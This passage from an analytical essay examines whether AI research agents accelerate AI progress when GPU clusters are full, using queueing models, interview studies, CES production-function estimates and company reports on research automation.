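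For a given number of streams, the cluster is full whenever researcher time is below *S* × (*N*/*m* − 1), which is 48 hours with 30 streams. Researchers in the central case could therefore spend 48 hours on each experiment instead of 24 and still finish 10 a day, with no queue. If this view is right, rushing is pointless on a full cluster, and researchers might as well use the time to think harder about what to submit.

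People do overlook bottlenecks in practice. *Bounds on Performance*, a chapter of a textbook on analysing computer systems, describes an insurance company that considered replacing slow computers at twenty sites with machines that had a much faster disk and a slightly slower processor. After talking to the vendor, the company expected performance to improve by a factor of 1.5 to 2. But the processor was the bottleneck. Each transaction needed 4.6 seconds of processor time on the old machine and about 5.1 on the new one, while disk time fell from 4 seconds to 1.9. Modelling showed that the new machine would perform worse under heavy load, and tests confirmed this for sites with roughly fifteen or more terminals.

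### What randomness does

The formulas give upper limits that real groups approach. They assume that a job is always waiting for a free slot when there are enough streams, and that jobs never compete for a slot when there are few. Near the crossover, neither assumption holds. Sometimes several results come back together, so slots sit idle while people analyse them, and a day later the next jobs all arrive at once and have to queue.

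The correction can be calculated exactly if run times follow the exponential distribution from the last section. With 20 streams and 24 hours of researcher time, the group finishes 9.3 experiments a day and the cycle takes 51.7 hours, compared with 10 experiments and 48 hours under the limiting formulas. Halving researcher time raises output to just under 10 and cuts the cycle to 48.1 hours, a small gain where the limiting formulas give none.

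The correction nearly vanishes away from the crossover. Thirty streams keep ten slots busy more than 99.9% of the time, because the queue holds about a day's work for the whole cluster, enough to last through a night with few submissions. Ten streams never queue for ten slots. More uneven run times would usually widen the range around the crossover where the correction matters, but a group with three times as many streams as slots is well outside that range.

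A real cluster may also have a lower ceiling than *m*/*S*. If large jobs block small ones, as in the earlier example where utilisation couldn't exceed 55%, the ceiling is the output at which the queue stops clearing, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

### Agents on the same GPUs

The agents also need GPUs, because a chip has to run the language model each time an agent reads a file or writes a line of code. This is called inference, as opposed to training. If the agents' inference runs on the research cluster, it leaves fewer GPUs for experiments, so faster researchers can reduce output.

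Suppose agents take one compute slot in ten, so output falls from 10 experiments a day to 9. With 30 streams and researcher time halved to 12 hours, the cycle takes 80 hours, up from 72 before agents. With 60 streams it takes 160 hours.

One slot of inference shared among 9 experiments a day comes to about 2.7 slot-hours per experiment. To break even, the agents would have to cut the average experiment's GPU time from 24 hours to 21.3, or about 11%, for example by catching jobs that are going to fail. That is a modest cut, but writing code faster doesn't contribute to it. The next section covers whether run time can fall much further.

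Below the crossover, giving up a slot hardly matters. The group with 10 streams could do so and still finish about 6.7 experiments a day, up from 5.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental compute and inference compute as separate inputs to improving algorithms. If the two are strong complements, meaning neither is much use without the other, a shortage of either can hold back progress. Whether they compete for the same chips depends on how a company divides its budget. Agents that run on somebody else's servers don't directly use the research cluster, but the money spent on them could have bought more GPUs.

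### Who holds the view, and why

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what researchers expect. In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked each to imagine that the company replaced every employee with 30 digital copies who had the same skills and thought 30 times as fast, which comes to 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and there would be enough extra compute to run the copies, so they would not take compute from experiments.

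The interviewers first asked about a real project, at least a month long, that the interviewee had worked on, and how long it would have taken in this world. Then they asked how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes three, ten or thirty years.

Most of the five named the run time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that compute already limited experiments because there was a backlog of tasks to run, so adding much more labour wouldn't produce an enormous speed-up. Another listed many things the copies could improve, from the model's architecture to the choice of training data, but said they would still need compute to test each one.

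| Interviewee | The past project | Overall progress | Gain from prioritising resources better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' worth in 2; 30 years' worth in 10 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | About the same as removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, perhaps much more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years' worth in 0.3; 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 | Very little |
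| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 | 5% |

Forethought summarises the overall pace as 2 to 20 times faster, with a great deal of uncertainty. That is far less than the 900-fold increase in labour, which strongly supports the idea that something other than labour sets the pace. But the closed-loop model gives no speedup for a full cluster, and none of the five said that progress would stay the same. They expected the copies to get more out of each GPU-hour through fewer bugs, better designs and smaller experiments, but disagreed widely about how much. Their estimates of the gain from better prioritisation range from 5% to a factor of 100.

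The interviewees also thought compute would constrain small experiments less than large ones. Writing the code tends to take most of the effort in a small experiment, while the bugs in a large one have usually been fixed at small scale before launch. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, though. One interviewee pointed out that some techniques fail in small models but work in big ones.

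The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks. The interviewers considered them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. If they were right, the answers about compute are slightly stronger evidence, because they run against the group's leanings. The interviews also took place before agents could do much of the work, so the answers are guesses rather than reports of experience.

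A reader of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about technology and China, makes the argument more confidently in a comment. The reader says each research team at a top AI company gets a compute budget in advance and always queues enough experiments to keep it about 100% busy. In that case, a new researcher speeds up progress only if her ideas are better than the average researcher's, and the commenter doesn't expect automated researchers to manage that soon. The commenter gives no supporting figures, so the cluster records covered in a later section are a better guide to whether research GPUs are really full.

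Some people in online discussions of AI progress also argue that a shortage of programmers isn't holding back AI companies' experiments, because the companies have a great deal of money and would have hired more programmers if it were. This is suggestive, but good research engineers are scarce and large teams are hard to coordinate, so a company may want ten times as much engineering and still have no sensible way to get it by hiring.

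Erdil and Barnett (2025) make a stronger claim than the interviewees. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), they argue that automating AI research would probably not by itself speed up AI progress.

### The economists' version

The closed-loop model has a sharp corner: labour helps fully up to the crossover and then not at all. Economists often use a smoother formula, the CES production function (for constant elasticity of substitution), in which one input can partly stand in for another. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks applies it to AI research:

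*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is compute, *L* is the combined labour of people and AI systems, and *α* is the weight on compute, which the note sets to one half. The number *ρ* describes how well labour can replace compute. If *ρ* is below zero, adding labour without more compute can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. As *ρ* becomes more negative, the ceiling falls and the pace levels off more abruptly as labour grows. At minus infinity, the formula gives the smaller of *K* and *L*, like the formula for streams and slots.

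The table gives the pace of research as a multiple of today's, with compute held fixed. The last column applies the formula to the 900-fold increase in labour from the interviews.

| *ρ* | With unlimited labour | With 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | No ceiling | 30 |

Epoch AI has used an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of −0.4, and warned that complementarity of that strength would soon stop any acceleration that came from software alone. Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide and puts *ρ* for AI research between −0.2 and 0, for reasons covered in the next section. The interviews can't settle this, because their range of 2 to 20 fits almost every row of the table and the interviewees also assumed that compute would keep growing.

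*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate directly how well compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. In its baseline model they are strong substitutes, so a company could make up for scarce GPUs with more thinking. An alternative model accounts for the rising expense of experiments near the size of the largest models. In that model, compute and labour are such strong complements that one can hardly replace the other, which is close to the sharp corner of the closed-loop model. Both results rest on scarce data about research compute and wages. The dispute then depends on how big an experiment has to be to teach researchers anything about the biggest models, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence on that unclear.

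### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that output doesn't change depends on the number of slots staying at ten. That is reasonable over a few weeks, because GPUs take time to order and install, but not over a year or two. One of the Forethought interviewees expected companies to use their abundant labour to acquire more compute. In the central case, doubling the slots to 20 raises output from 10 to 15 experiments a day without AI assistance. If AI assistance also halves researcher time, output reaches 20. A developer that expects a large delivery of GPUs therefore has good reason to speed up its researchers beforehand.

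The argument also assumes that run time stays the same. The main reply to this view is that AI assistance can shorten jobs, which raises the ceiling, *m*/*S*. The ceiling can also fall. If, as the largest models grow, experiments need twice as many GPUs to stay informative, ten slots become five and output halves, however good the assistants are.

Finally, the model gives every experiment the same value. One interviewee suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. If so, a group limited to 10 experiments a day could still learn much faster by choosing better ones. The ChinaTalk commenter's argument is consistent with this, since it applies only to researchers whose ideas are no better than average.

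*TasteVal* (2026) measures how much AI systems get out of a fixed amount of experimental compute. Claude Opus 5.0 got more out of it when it used more inference for thinking. In one setting, the model had to keep thinking while its experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would stop a run early. On a full cluster, thinking during a run adds no cycle time, though it does use GPUs.

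A cluster can also be nearly full of jobs that nobody needed to run, and a backlog on such a cluster is weak evidence that research is short of GPUs. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested how well AI agents schedule experiments on simulated GPUs. In one run, the agent kept its GPUs 93% busy but took 19 hours to do work that a careful schedule finishes in 4. Of the 24 runs that kept the GPUs at least 90% busy, 16 exceeded the threshold for waste that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers had kept the nine tasks because agents wasted time on them, so the results don't show how common such waste is.

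## The view that AI assistance still raises output

People who expect AI assistance to raise output despite scarce GPUs make two arguments. The first is that many groups run out of hands-on time before they run out of GPUs, so an assistant that saves hands-on time lets them run more experiments. The second is that an assistant can reduce the GPU time needed for each useful result, which raises output even on a full cluster. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies describing their own work, and it is stronger for savings in hands-on time than for savings in GPU time.

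### When people run out of hours before GPUs

The closed-loop model of the last section has one limit for streams and one for slots. A group also has only so many working hours:

throughput ≤ working hours per day / hands-on hours per experiment

The same ten slots can finish 10 experiments a day if each job runs for 24 hours. If each experiment also needs 7.5 hours of hands-on time, ten people working eight-hour days can handle 10.7 a day, slightly more than the slots can finish. An assistant that halves their hands-on time shortens their days but doesn't produce more results. Five people can handle only 5.3 experiments a day, which leaves the cluster about half idle. The same assistant lets them finish close to 10, with each person looking after about four open experiments instead of two.

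The hands-on argument is therefore correct for the group of five but wrong for the group of ten. A report that people write code faster isn't enough to tell which group they resemble, so a count of finished experiments is more useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the fullest company account. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of agent running time) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was below total human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

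These figures measure inputs to research. An agent that runs for eight hours adds a workday whether or not it solves the problem, and one person can have several running at once. The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to a measure of output. It rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose along with it, but OpenAI notes that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025.

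Extra compute alone could explain part of the increase in experiments per person. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Chips per employee would then grow by roughly 10% to 65% a year. If experiments stayed the same size, the number per person could rise that much without agents. OpenAI published no figure for compute per researcher, so outsiders cannot subtract this effect from the trend.

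Counting experiments also gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a week-long run. In August, new security rules moved GPUs from OpenAI's newest model to other models, which may have changed the mix of experiments as well as their number.

OpenAI also has evidence that its researchers began asking colleagues for help less often. In January they used agents mainly to write code. By August they used them more for every kind of task, with notable growth in monitoring runs and technical help. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments noticed fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the requests moved to.

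A researcher whose job fails for reasons she doesn't understand has to wait for a colleague who does. Schedulers don't log that wait, but AI assistance can shorten it. In the earlier example of a crashed job, the researcher took seven hours to notice the failure and three more to fix it. An agent that noticed immediately and fixed the fault in one hour would cut nine hours from the 107-hour cycle. The result would arrive nine hours sooner if the cluster had idle slots. If the cluster were full, the repaired job would join the queue nine hours sooner, but the average cycle would be no shorter.

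The OpenAI figures therefore fit this view, but they would look much the same if new hardware had accounted for most of the increase. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind these metrics, and mentions compute as one constraint that may matter more as others ease. A later OpenAI post about the growing range of work that customers find worth paying for repeated the 3.1 figure without updating it.

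### A dozen ideas on the attention of one

Li, Li and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked at hands-on time more directly. *Auto-RecSys* describes their system of agents, which runs experiments on the company's recommendation models. These models predict what each user will want to see. A research cycle on them often takes three to seven days, and a single training run can take up days of that time.

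When an agent launches a long job, its session has often ended by the time the job finishes. Auto-RecSys handles this by keeping a separate file for each idea in storage that every server can reach. The file records whether the idea is being implemented, validated, trained, debugged or analysed, so any new session can read it, check on the training job and continue the work. Several ideas can be at different stages at once, and a crash in one doesn't affect the others.

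The researcher picks the ideas and reviews the implementation. The agents validate the code, submit the job, monitor it, recover from failures and analyse the result. Li and colleagues say this cuts hands-on effort from hours or days per idea to minutes, so researchers can cover more than a dozen ideas with the attention one used to need. Researchers can also switch the reviews off, but Li and colleagues favour that only for low-risk ideas on models the system has good information about, since unsupervised agents may use training runs on weak ideas. The time estimates are broad and their own, and they did not time a group with the system against a group without it.

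They did not compare whole cycle times either. They explain that training takes up most of the elapsed time and the system doesn't shorten it, and that the system can't control the wait in the cluster's queue.

Suppose a cycle takes five days, three of them training. A researcher who runs one idea at a time finishes 0.2 ideas a day and keeps 0.6 of a cluster slot busy. If she ran twelve at once with the same cycle time, she would finish 2.4 a day and need 7.2 slots. With only one slot, she can finish one idea every three days, so each of the twelve takes 36 days and her output rises by two-thirds, to 0.33 ideas a day.

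The same arithmetic applies to a whole organisation. If jobs stay the same size and a cluster is already busy for a share *u* of the time, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*u*. The limit is 1.25 at 80% utilisation and about 1.05 at 95%. Output could rise twelvefold only if the cluster had been no more than about 8% busy, or if the organisation added many more GPUs.

A few people can still get the full benefit of AI assistance on a cluster that is mostly full. A 200-slot cluster at 80% utilisation has 40 idle slots on average, enough for about six researchers to go from one idea to twelve. Any more researchers doing the same would take slots from their colleagues. Early adopters' results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when everyone has the system.

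Li and colleagues report that the system handles several experiments a week. Someone running one experiment at a time in cycles of three to seven days would finish one or two a week. The system's output is higher, but the report contains no evidence of a dozenfold increase. Li and colleagues describe training time as a remaining bottleneck and hope to save GPU time by screening ideas on smaller stand-ins for the real models.

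### Fewer GPU-hours per result

On a full cluster, the number of slots and the run time determine output, so a shorter run time raises it. The last section ended with 30 streams on 10 slots, 12 hours of researcher time, 24-hour jobs and output capped at 10 jobs a day. Halving the run time to 12 hours doubles output to 20 jobs a day and shortens the cycle from 72 hours to 36.

Leaving out randomness, the same 30 streams and 10 slots give:

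| Run time | Output per day (cycle time) with 24 hours of researcher time | Output per day (cycle time) with 12 hours of researcher time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10 (72 hours) | 10 (72 hours) |
| 12 hours | 20 (36 hours) | 20 (36 hours) |
| 8 hours | 22.5 (32 hours) | 30 (24 hours) |
| 6 hours | 24 (30 hours) | 40 (18 hours) |

Faster researchers do not raise output in the top two rows, but they raise it by a third or more in the bottom two, because shorter jobs empty the queue and the pace then depends on people again. Hands-on time therefore matters too. Twenty experiments a day at the old 7.5 hours each would take 150 hours of attention, or nearly nineteen people. At 3.75 hours each they take 75 hours, the same as the group already worked on ten. A developer that shortened its jobs without reducing its researchers' hands-on time per experiment might not have enough people to use the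 extra capacity.

There are at least four ways an assistant could shorten jobs or avoid them, and the evidence for each differs a good deal.

AI assistance can make the training code faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new Claude model. The model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

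If this speedup had carried over to real jobs, a 24-hour run would finish in under half an hour. Anthropic warns against that reading, because the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The fair comparison is between models, or between a model and a person, on the same code. Code that a company has already tuned leaves much less room. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a GPU routine that runs at 50% efficiency, which nobody can make more than twice as fast. Doubling the speed would be enough to double output in the table, but a company gets that gain only once. The gains are probably largest for one-off research code that nobody had time to tune.

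Small tests can also replace large ones. Suppose a group has ten ideas, and a full test of each takes 24 slot-hours, for a total of 240. It could instead test every idea at one-tenth the size and run only the best three in full, which takes 24 + 72 = 96 slot-hours. The same GPUs could get through 2.5 times as many ideas. But the small test will sometimes discard an idea that would have worked at full size. If it loses one good idea in three, the group still finds about 1.7 times as many good ideas per GPU-hour as it would with full runs alone. If it loses more than 60% of them, full runs alone would have found more.

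Anthropic's best-known research demonstration shows both what small tests can do and how they can mislead. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's flawed answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Anthropic reported that nine Claude agents then closed 97% in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about 89 each, and inference and model training cost roughly $18,000.

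Anthropic's experiment used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the larger with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so agents could try a great many ideas for little money. The winning method closed 94% of the gap on a new set of mathematics problems but only 47% on coding, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay. The coding result was still double the human baseline. Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

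People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the agents could check every idea against a number. Many research questions have no such number. The $18,000 covers both the agents' inference and the training they ordered, so we can't work out the GPU time per useful result from it. The project is good evidence that agents can replace a lot of human work where experiments need little compute and are easy to score, but weak evidence about experiments near the size of the largest models, which use the most GPUs.

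An assistant that watches a run can stop it early if it is going badly. If half of all 24-hour runs turn out badly and the assistant can tell after six hours, the average run takes 15 hours, and ten slots can finish 16 runs a day instead of 10. A person could do the same during the day, but an assistant can also do it overnight. The saving depends on early results predicting later ones, and the assistant would wrongly stop a run testing a change that starts slowly but wins in the end.

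Finally, an assistant can prevent broken jobs. How much GPU time this saves depends on how late the jobs break. If one submission in five fails, there are on average 0.25 failed jobs for each finished experiment. If they crash after an hour, they use only about 0.25 slot-hours per experiment, and the main loss is time spent in the queue. If they run for the full 24 hours and only then turn out to be useless, as with the filter that deleted half of Wikipedia, they use 6 slot-hours, and the average experiment takes 30 slot-hours instead of 24. Preventing all of these silent faults would raise the ceiling on output by a quarter.

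Auto-RecSys gives some evidence on crashes. After each experiment, the agents write down what went wrong and how they fixed it, in a document that later agents read before starting. Li and colleagues counted the steps that agents spent recovering from operational failures, such as wrong hardware settings or mismatched software versions, over 31 successive experiments on one model. The count fell from 4.0 steps per experiment to 1.3. It jumped when engineers changed the underlying model at experiment 21, because many of the old lessons no longer applied. It then fell to 0.5 over the last six experiments, five of which needed no recovery steps.

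This evidence comes from one model and one system, with no comparison group, but the jump and recovery make the explanation more believable, since a general improvement in the agents wouldn't have caused the jump. The count leaves out bugs in the experimental code itself, which are more likely to cause silent faults. The agents also learned to skip the quick local test on servers without a GPU and submit straight to the cluster, which could use more GPU time.

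The agents' own inference uses compute, which works against all four kinds of saving. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grows 100-fold can't have started above 1%. If it started at 0.1%, it is now 10%, which leaves 90% for everything else. Agents would then have to cut GPU time per experiment by about 10% to keep output the same.

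### Whether labour can replace compute

Tuning code, designing smaller tests and deciding when to stop all use thought to save GPU-hours. The number *ρ* in the economists' formula describes how far thought can replace GPU-hours.

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson gives several reasons to think that *ρ* is closer to zero in AI research than in factories. Economists usually estimate it from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and nobody knows whether the formula holds when labour grows a thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise in days or weeks.

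The economic estimates also account for additional workers but not for more capable ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would make progress six times as fast with researchers who were all as good as its best one as with researchers who were all of median ability.

Davidson's most important argument here is that compute matters because researchers need it to run experiments, and better algorithms let them run more. If researchers halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, they can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same GPUs. One objection is that the informative experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten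 years. If these large experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

This reply is strong against the claim that only near-frontier experiments matter, but weaker against the more modest claim that a company needs some of them. A method for teaching a model to reason or use tools may show no effect in a model too small to learn it, in which case a company that could test only small models would never find out that the method works in larger ones.

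Davidson also thinks the factory estimates imply ceilings that are too low, such as sixfold for a *ρ* of −0.4. He finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, based on imagining what such labour could do and talking to researchers. But the lowest answers in the Forethought interviews were around twofold, even with compute still growing, so some researchers apparently find low ceilings believable. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that companies could, without more hardware, improve their algorithms enough in under a year to match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

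In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approach the question by imagining slower staff. They compare three companies that each have the same total compute, 10 million years of time on an H100 (a type of Nvidia GPU).

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
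| Their ability | None above today's median | Like today's companies | All near today's best |

The comparison gives people different amounts of time with the same total compute, as a stand-in for making them think faster or slower. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The gap between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is about as large as the gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, so anyone who agrees with his guess should expect AutomatedCorp to be at least roughly ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is about 20 times.

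The argument's weak point is its assumption that speeding researchers up changes output as much as slowing them down. In the closed-loop model with 30 streams and 10 slots, making researchers 50 times slower raises researcher time per experiment from 24 hours to 1,200 and cuts output from 10 experiments a day to about 0.6. Making them 50 times faster leaves output at 10. Greenblatt and Lifland consider this objection using the example of a wheat farmer, whose harvest would fall sharply with a hundredth of the water but hardly rise with a hundred times as much.

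They answer that research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude in about twelve years, so there is no narrow range in which the two inputs happen to balance. They also ask the reader to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could go through the same exercise, with NormalCorp as the imaginary fast company. They see no reason why human speed should happen to be the point where more speed stops helping.

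One possible answer is that being near the corner is no coincidence, because companies choose how many GPUs to buy and how many people to hire, and a company that spends sensibly keeps the two roughly in balance. Companies also adapt their methods to the mix they have, so a firm suddenly given far slower staff would do worse than one that had always had them. The thought experiment therefore makes SlowCorp look worse than it should, and AutomatedCorp might also need time before it could use its new staff well. Greenblatt and Lifland recognise the balance argument but doubt that it matters much, because companies can't hire people who are much faster, whatever they pay. The thought experiment can show where someone thinks the corner is, but it contains no data on where the corner actually is.

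Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to get such data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the 2025 paper whose two models gave opposite answers in the last section. They looked at how much research compute and how many staff OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will use more of it per employee, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other. Their first regression is

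log(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ × log(*w*/*r*)

*K* is research compute, *L* is staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage rise in compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. It is related to the earlier number by *ρ* = 1 − 1/σ, so the inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which makes *ρ* about 0.6, and there is no ceiling when *ρ* is above zero.

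Their second version replaces *K* with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, *K*/*T*, where *T* is the compute in its largest training run. Each of these costs *r* × *T*. Putting both into the first equation and rearranging gives

log(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ × log(*w*/*r*) + (1 − σ) × log(*T*)

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the margin of error includes zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace near-frontier experiments at all.

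The two versions give different results because one uses the price of compute per calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. The price per calculation fell and companies bought much more compute per employee, which suggests that compute can easily replace labor. Over the same years, the largest runs grew so much that near-frontier experiments became far more expensive. Companies kept paying for them instead of using more people, which suggests that research depends heavily on compute.

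Whitfill and Wu lean toward the second version, because adding *T* should not have changed the estimate so much if the first had been right. But they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they multiplied each company's training compute by a fixed ratio taken from a report on OpenAI in 2024. This makes *K*/*T* constant, so the second estimate depends only on changes in staff numbers, which include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

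Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a newer paper led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper describes the findings as inconclusive and has no better estimate of σ, but it gives a way to think about small changes without one. If a company spends its money sensibly, the last dollar spent on labour brings as much progress as the last dollar spent on compute. A 1% increase in an input that takes up a third of the budget then raises research effort by about a third of 1%.

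One estimate the paper cites is that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Using one-third as the weight on labour in the economists' formula, in place of the one-half used before, and keeping compute fixed, extra labour multiplies the pace of research as follows:

| *ρ* | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.30 | 3.16 |
| 0 | 1.26 | 2.15 |
| −0.4 | 1.23 | 1.75 |
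| −1 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| Minus infinity | 1 | 1 |

Doubling labour speeds up research by 20% to 30% for values of *ρ* down to −1. The debate over *ρ* therefore matters less for assistants that double what a researcher can do than for a future with hundreds of times as much labour. But the gain disappears at the sharp corner in the bottom row. It also shrinks as compute takes a larger share of the budget. If salaries were only a tenth of the budget, doubling labour would add about 7% when *ρ* is zero.

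Cunningham and his colleagues also estimate that, since coding agents appeared, better AI models have raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% for each point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. They think the figure is rising. Each generation of models would need to add about 15% per point for progress to keep accelerating by itself, but a gain of 9% would still mean more output. However, they based the estimate on engineers' reports of their own speed, so it assumes that faster engineers make research faster, which is the point in dispute.

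They suggest that AI companies settle the question by giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their results. This would be expensive, though less so if AI agents provided the extra labour. A still cheaper option is for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. In the closed-loop model, a group with 30 streams on 10 slots would gain nothing from twice the researchers and 50% from twice the compute. A group with 10 streams would double its output with twice the researchers but would have no use for the extra GPUs.

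## The view that human analysis becomes the limit

Saving GPU time or preparation time lets more jobs finish, and somebody has to work out what each result means. Some people therefore expect human analysis to limit the pace of research once AI systems do most of the other work. Their argument is the same as the one about GPUs, except that the limited resource is researchers' time rather than the cluster. The best evidence for it so far comes from software companies, where people review code that AI systems write.

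### A researcher with a queue

Suppose a researcher spends eight hours a day analysing results and each takes her two hours, as in the 72-hour experiment, so she can handle four a day. If three arrive on an average day, she is busy 75% of the time, and the single-slot formula gives an average wait of 2 × 0.75/0.25 = 6 working hours before she starts on a result. If 3.8 arrive, she is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is 38 working hours, or nearly five working days.

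As on the cluster, the waits would be half as long if every analysis took exactly the same time. The formula also assumes that results keep coming however far behind she falls. That doesn't fit a researcher who prepares her own experiments, because she can't start new ones while she is analyzing old ones. Agents can keep launching experiments while she works through the backlog.

Suppose agents keep 12 experiments open for her, and each needs two days for preparation, queueing and running. She still decides on four a day, so by Little's law the average cycle takes three days, including one day in which the result awaits her decision. With 24 experiments open, she decides on the same number each day, but the average cycle takes six days and the result awaits her decision for four of them.

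A cluster avoids most of this waiting by letting many slots share one queue. If ten researchers could each analyse any result, then at 95% utilisation they would get to a new one in about 3.3 working hours instead of 38. But the person who designed an experiment usually knows best what the result ought to look like and what might have gone wrong, so her colleagues can't easily analyse it for her. A laboratory with a thousand researchers may therefore behave more like a thousand separate queues than one large pool.

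Analysis adds another ceiling on throughput, alongside the limits set by staff hours and GPUs:

throughput ≤ hours available for analysis per day / hours of analysis per experiment

In the last section, a group of five people with ten slots could handle 5.3 experiments a day, because each experiment took 7.5 hours of their attention. Suppose agents take over everything except the two hours of analysis. The five could then analyse 20 results a day, but the GPUs could run only 10 experiments. If only two of the five know enough to judge the results, the group can analyse 8 a day. Some slots would be idle, and neither a better coding assistant nor more GPUs would raise output.

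### Projects that queue for engineers

Engineering firms had this problem long before AI assistance. Adler, Mandelbaum, Nguyen and Schwerer (1995), in *From Project to Process Management*, modelled a product development organisation as a network of queues, with engineers as workstations and projects as jobs moving between them. At any moment, a project was either being worked on or waiting for someone to work on it. Adler and colleagues used spreadsheets to divide development time into those two parts, and simulations to find out what made it longer.

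*Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1999) reports that engineers were the bottleneck in the process it studied. It recommended training technicians to take over some of the engineers' work, limiting the number of projects under way, not rushing some projects at the expense of others, and tracking how long projects took. Training technicians lets them share the engineers' queue. Limiting the number of projects reduces work in progress, which by Little's law shortens the cycle if output stays the same.

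Loch and Terwiesch studied changes to parts of a car's climate control system. A change typically needed no more than two weeks of work, but it could take months, and in extreme cases more than a year, because it spent most of that time waiting on somebody's desk.

Their simplified model of the process shows how one busy person can cause this. Twenty changes arrive each week, and one engineer simulates them all. Each simulation takes 1.6 hours, plus half an hour to set up the software. Handling the changes one at a time would take 105% of a 40-hour week. The engineer therefore simulates similar changes in pairs, with one set-up per pair, and is busy 92.5% of the time. Nobody else in the model spends more than half their time on these changes.

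Researchers have set-up costs too. Several of the engineers told Loch and Terwiesch that moving between projects cost them a lot of time, because they had to get back into each one. A researcher who looks after a dozen ideas may have to remind herself what a given experiment was for before she can judge it. If that takes half an hour, her capacity falls from 4 results a day to 3.2:

| Results arriving per day | Mean wait at 2 hours per result | Mean wait at 2.5 hours per result |
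|---|---|---|
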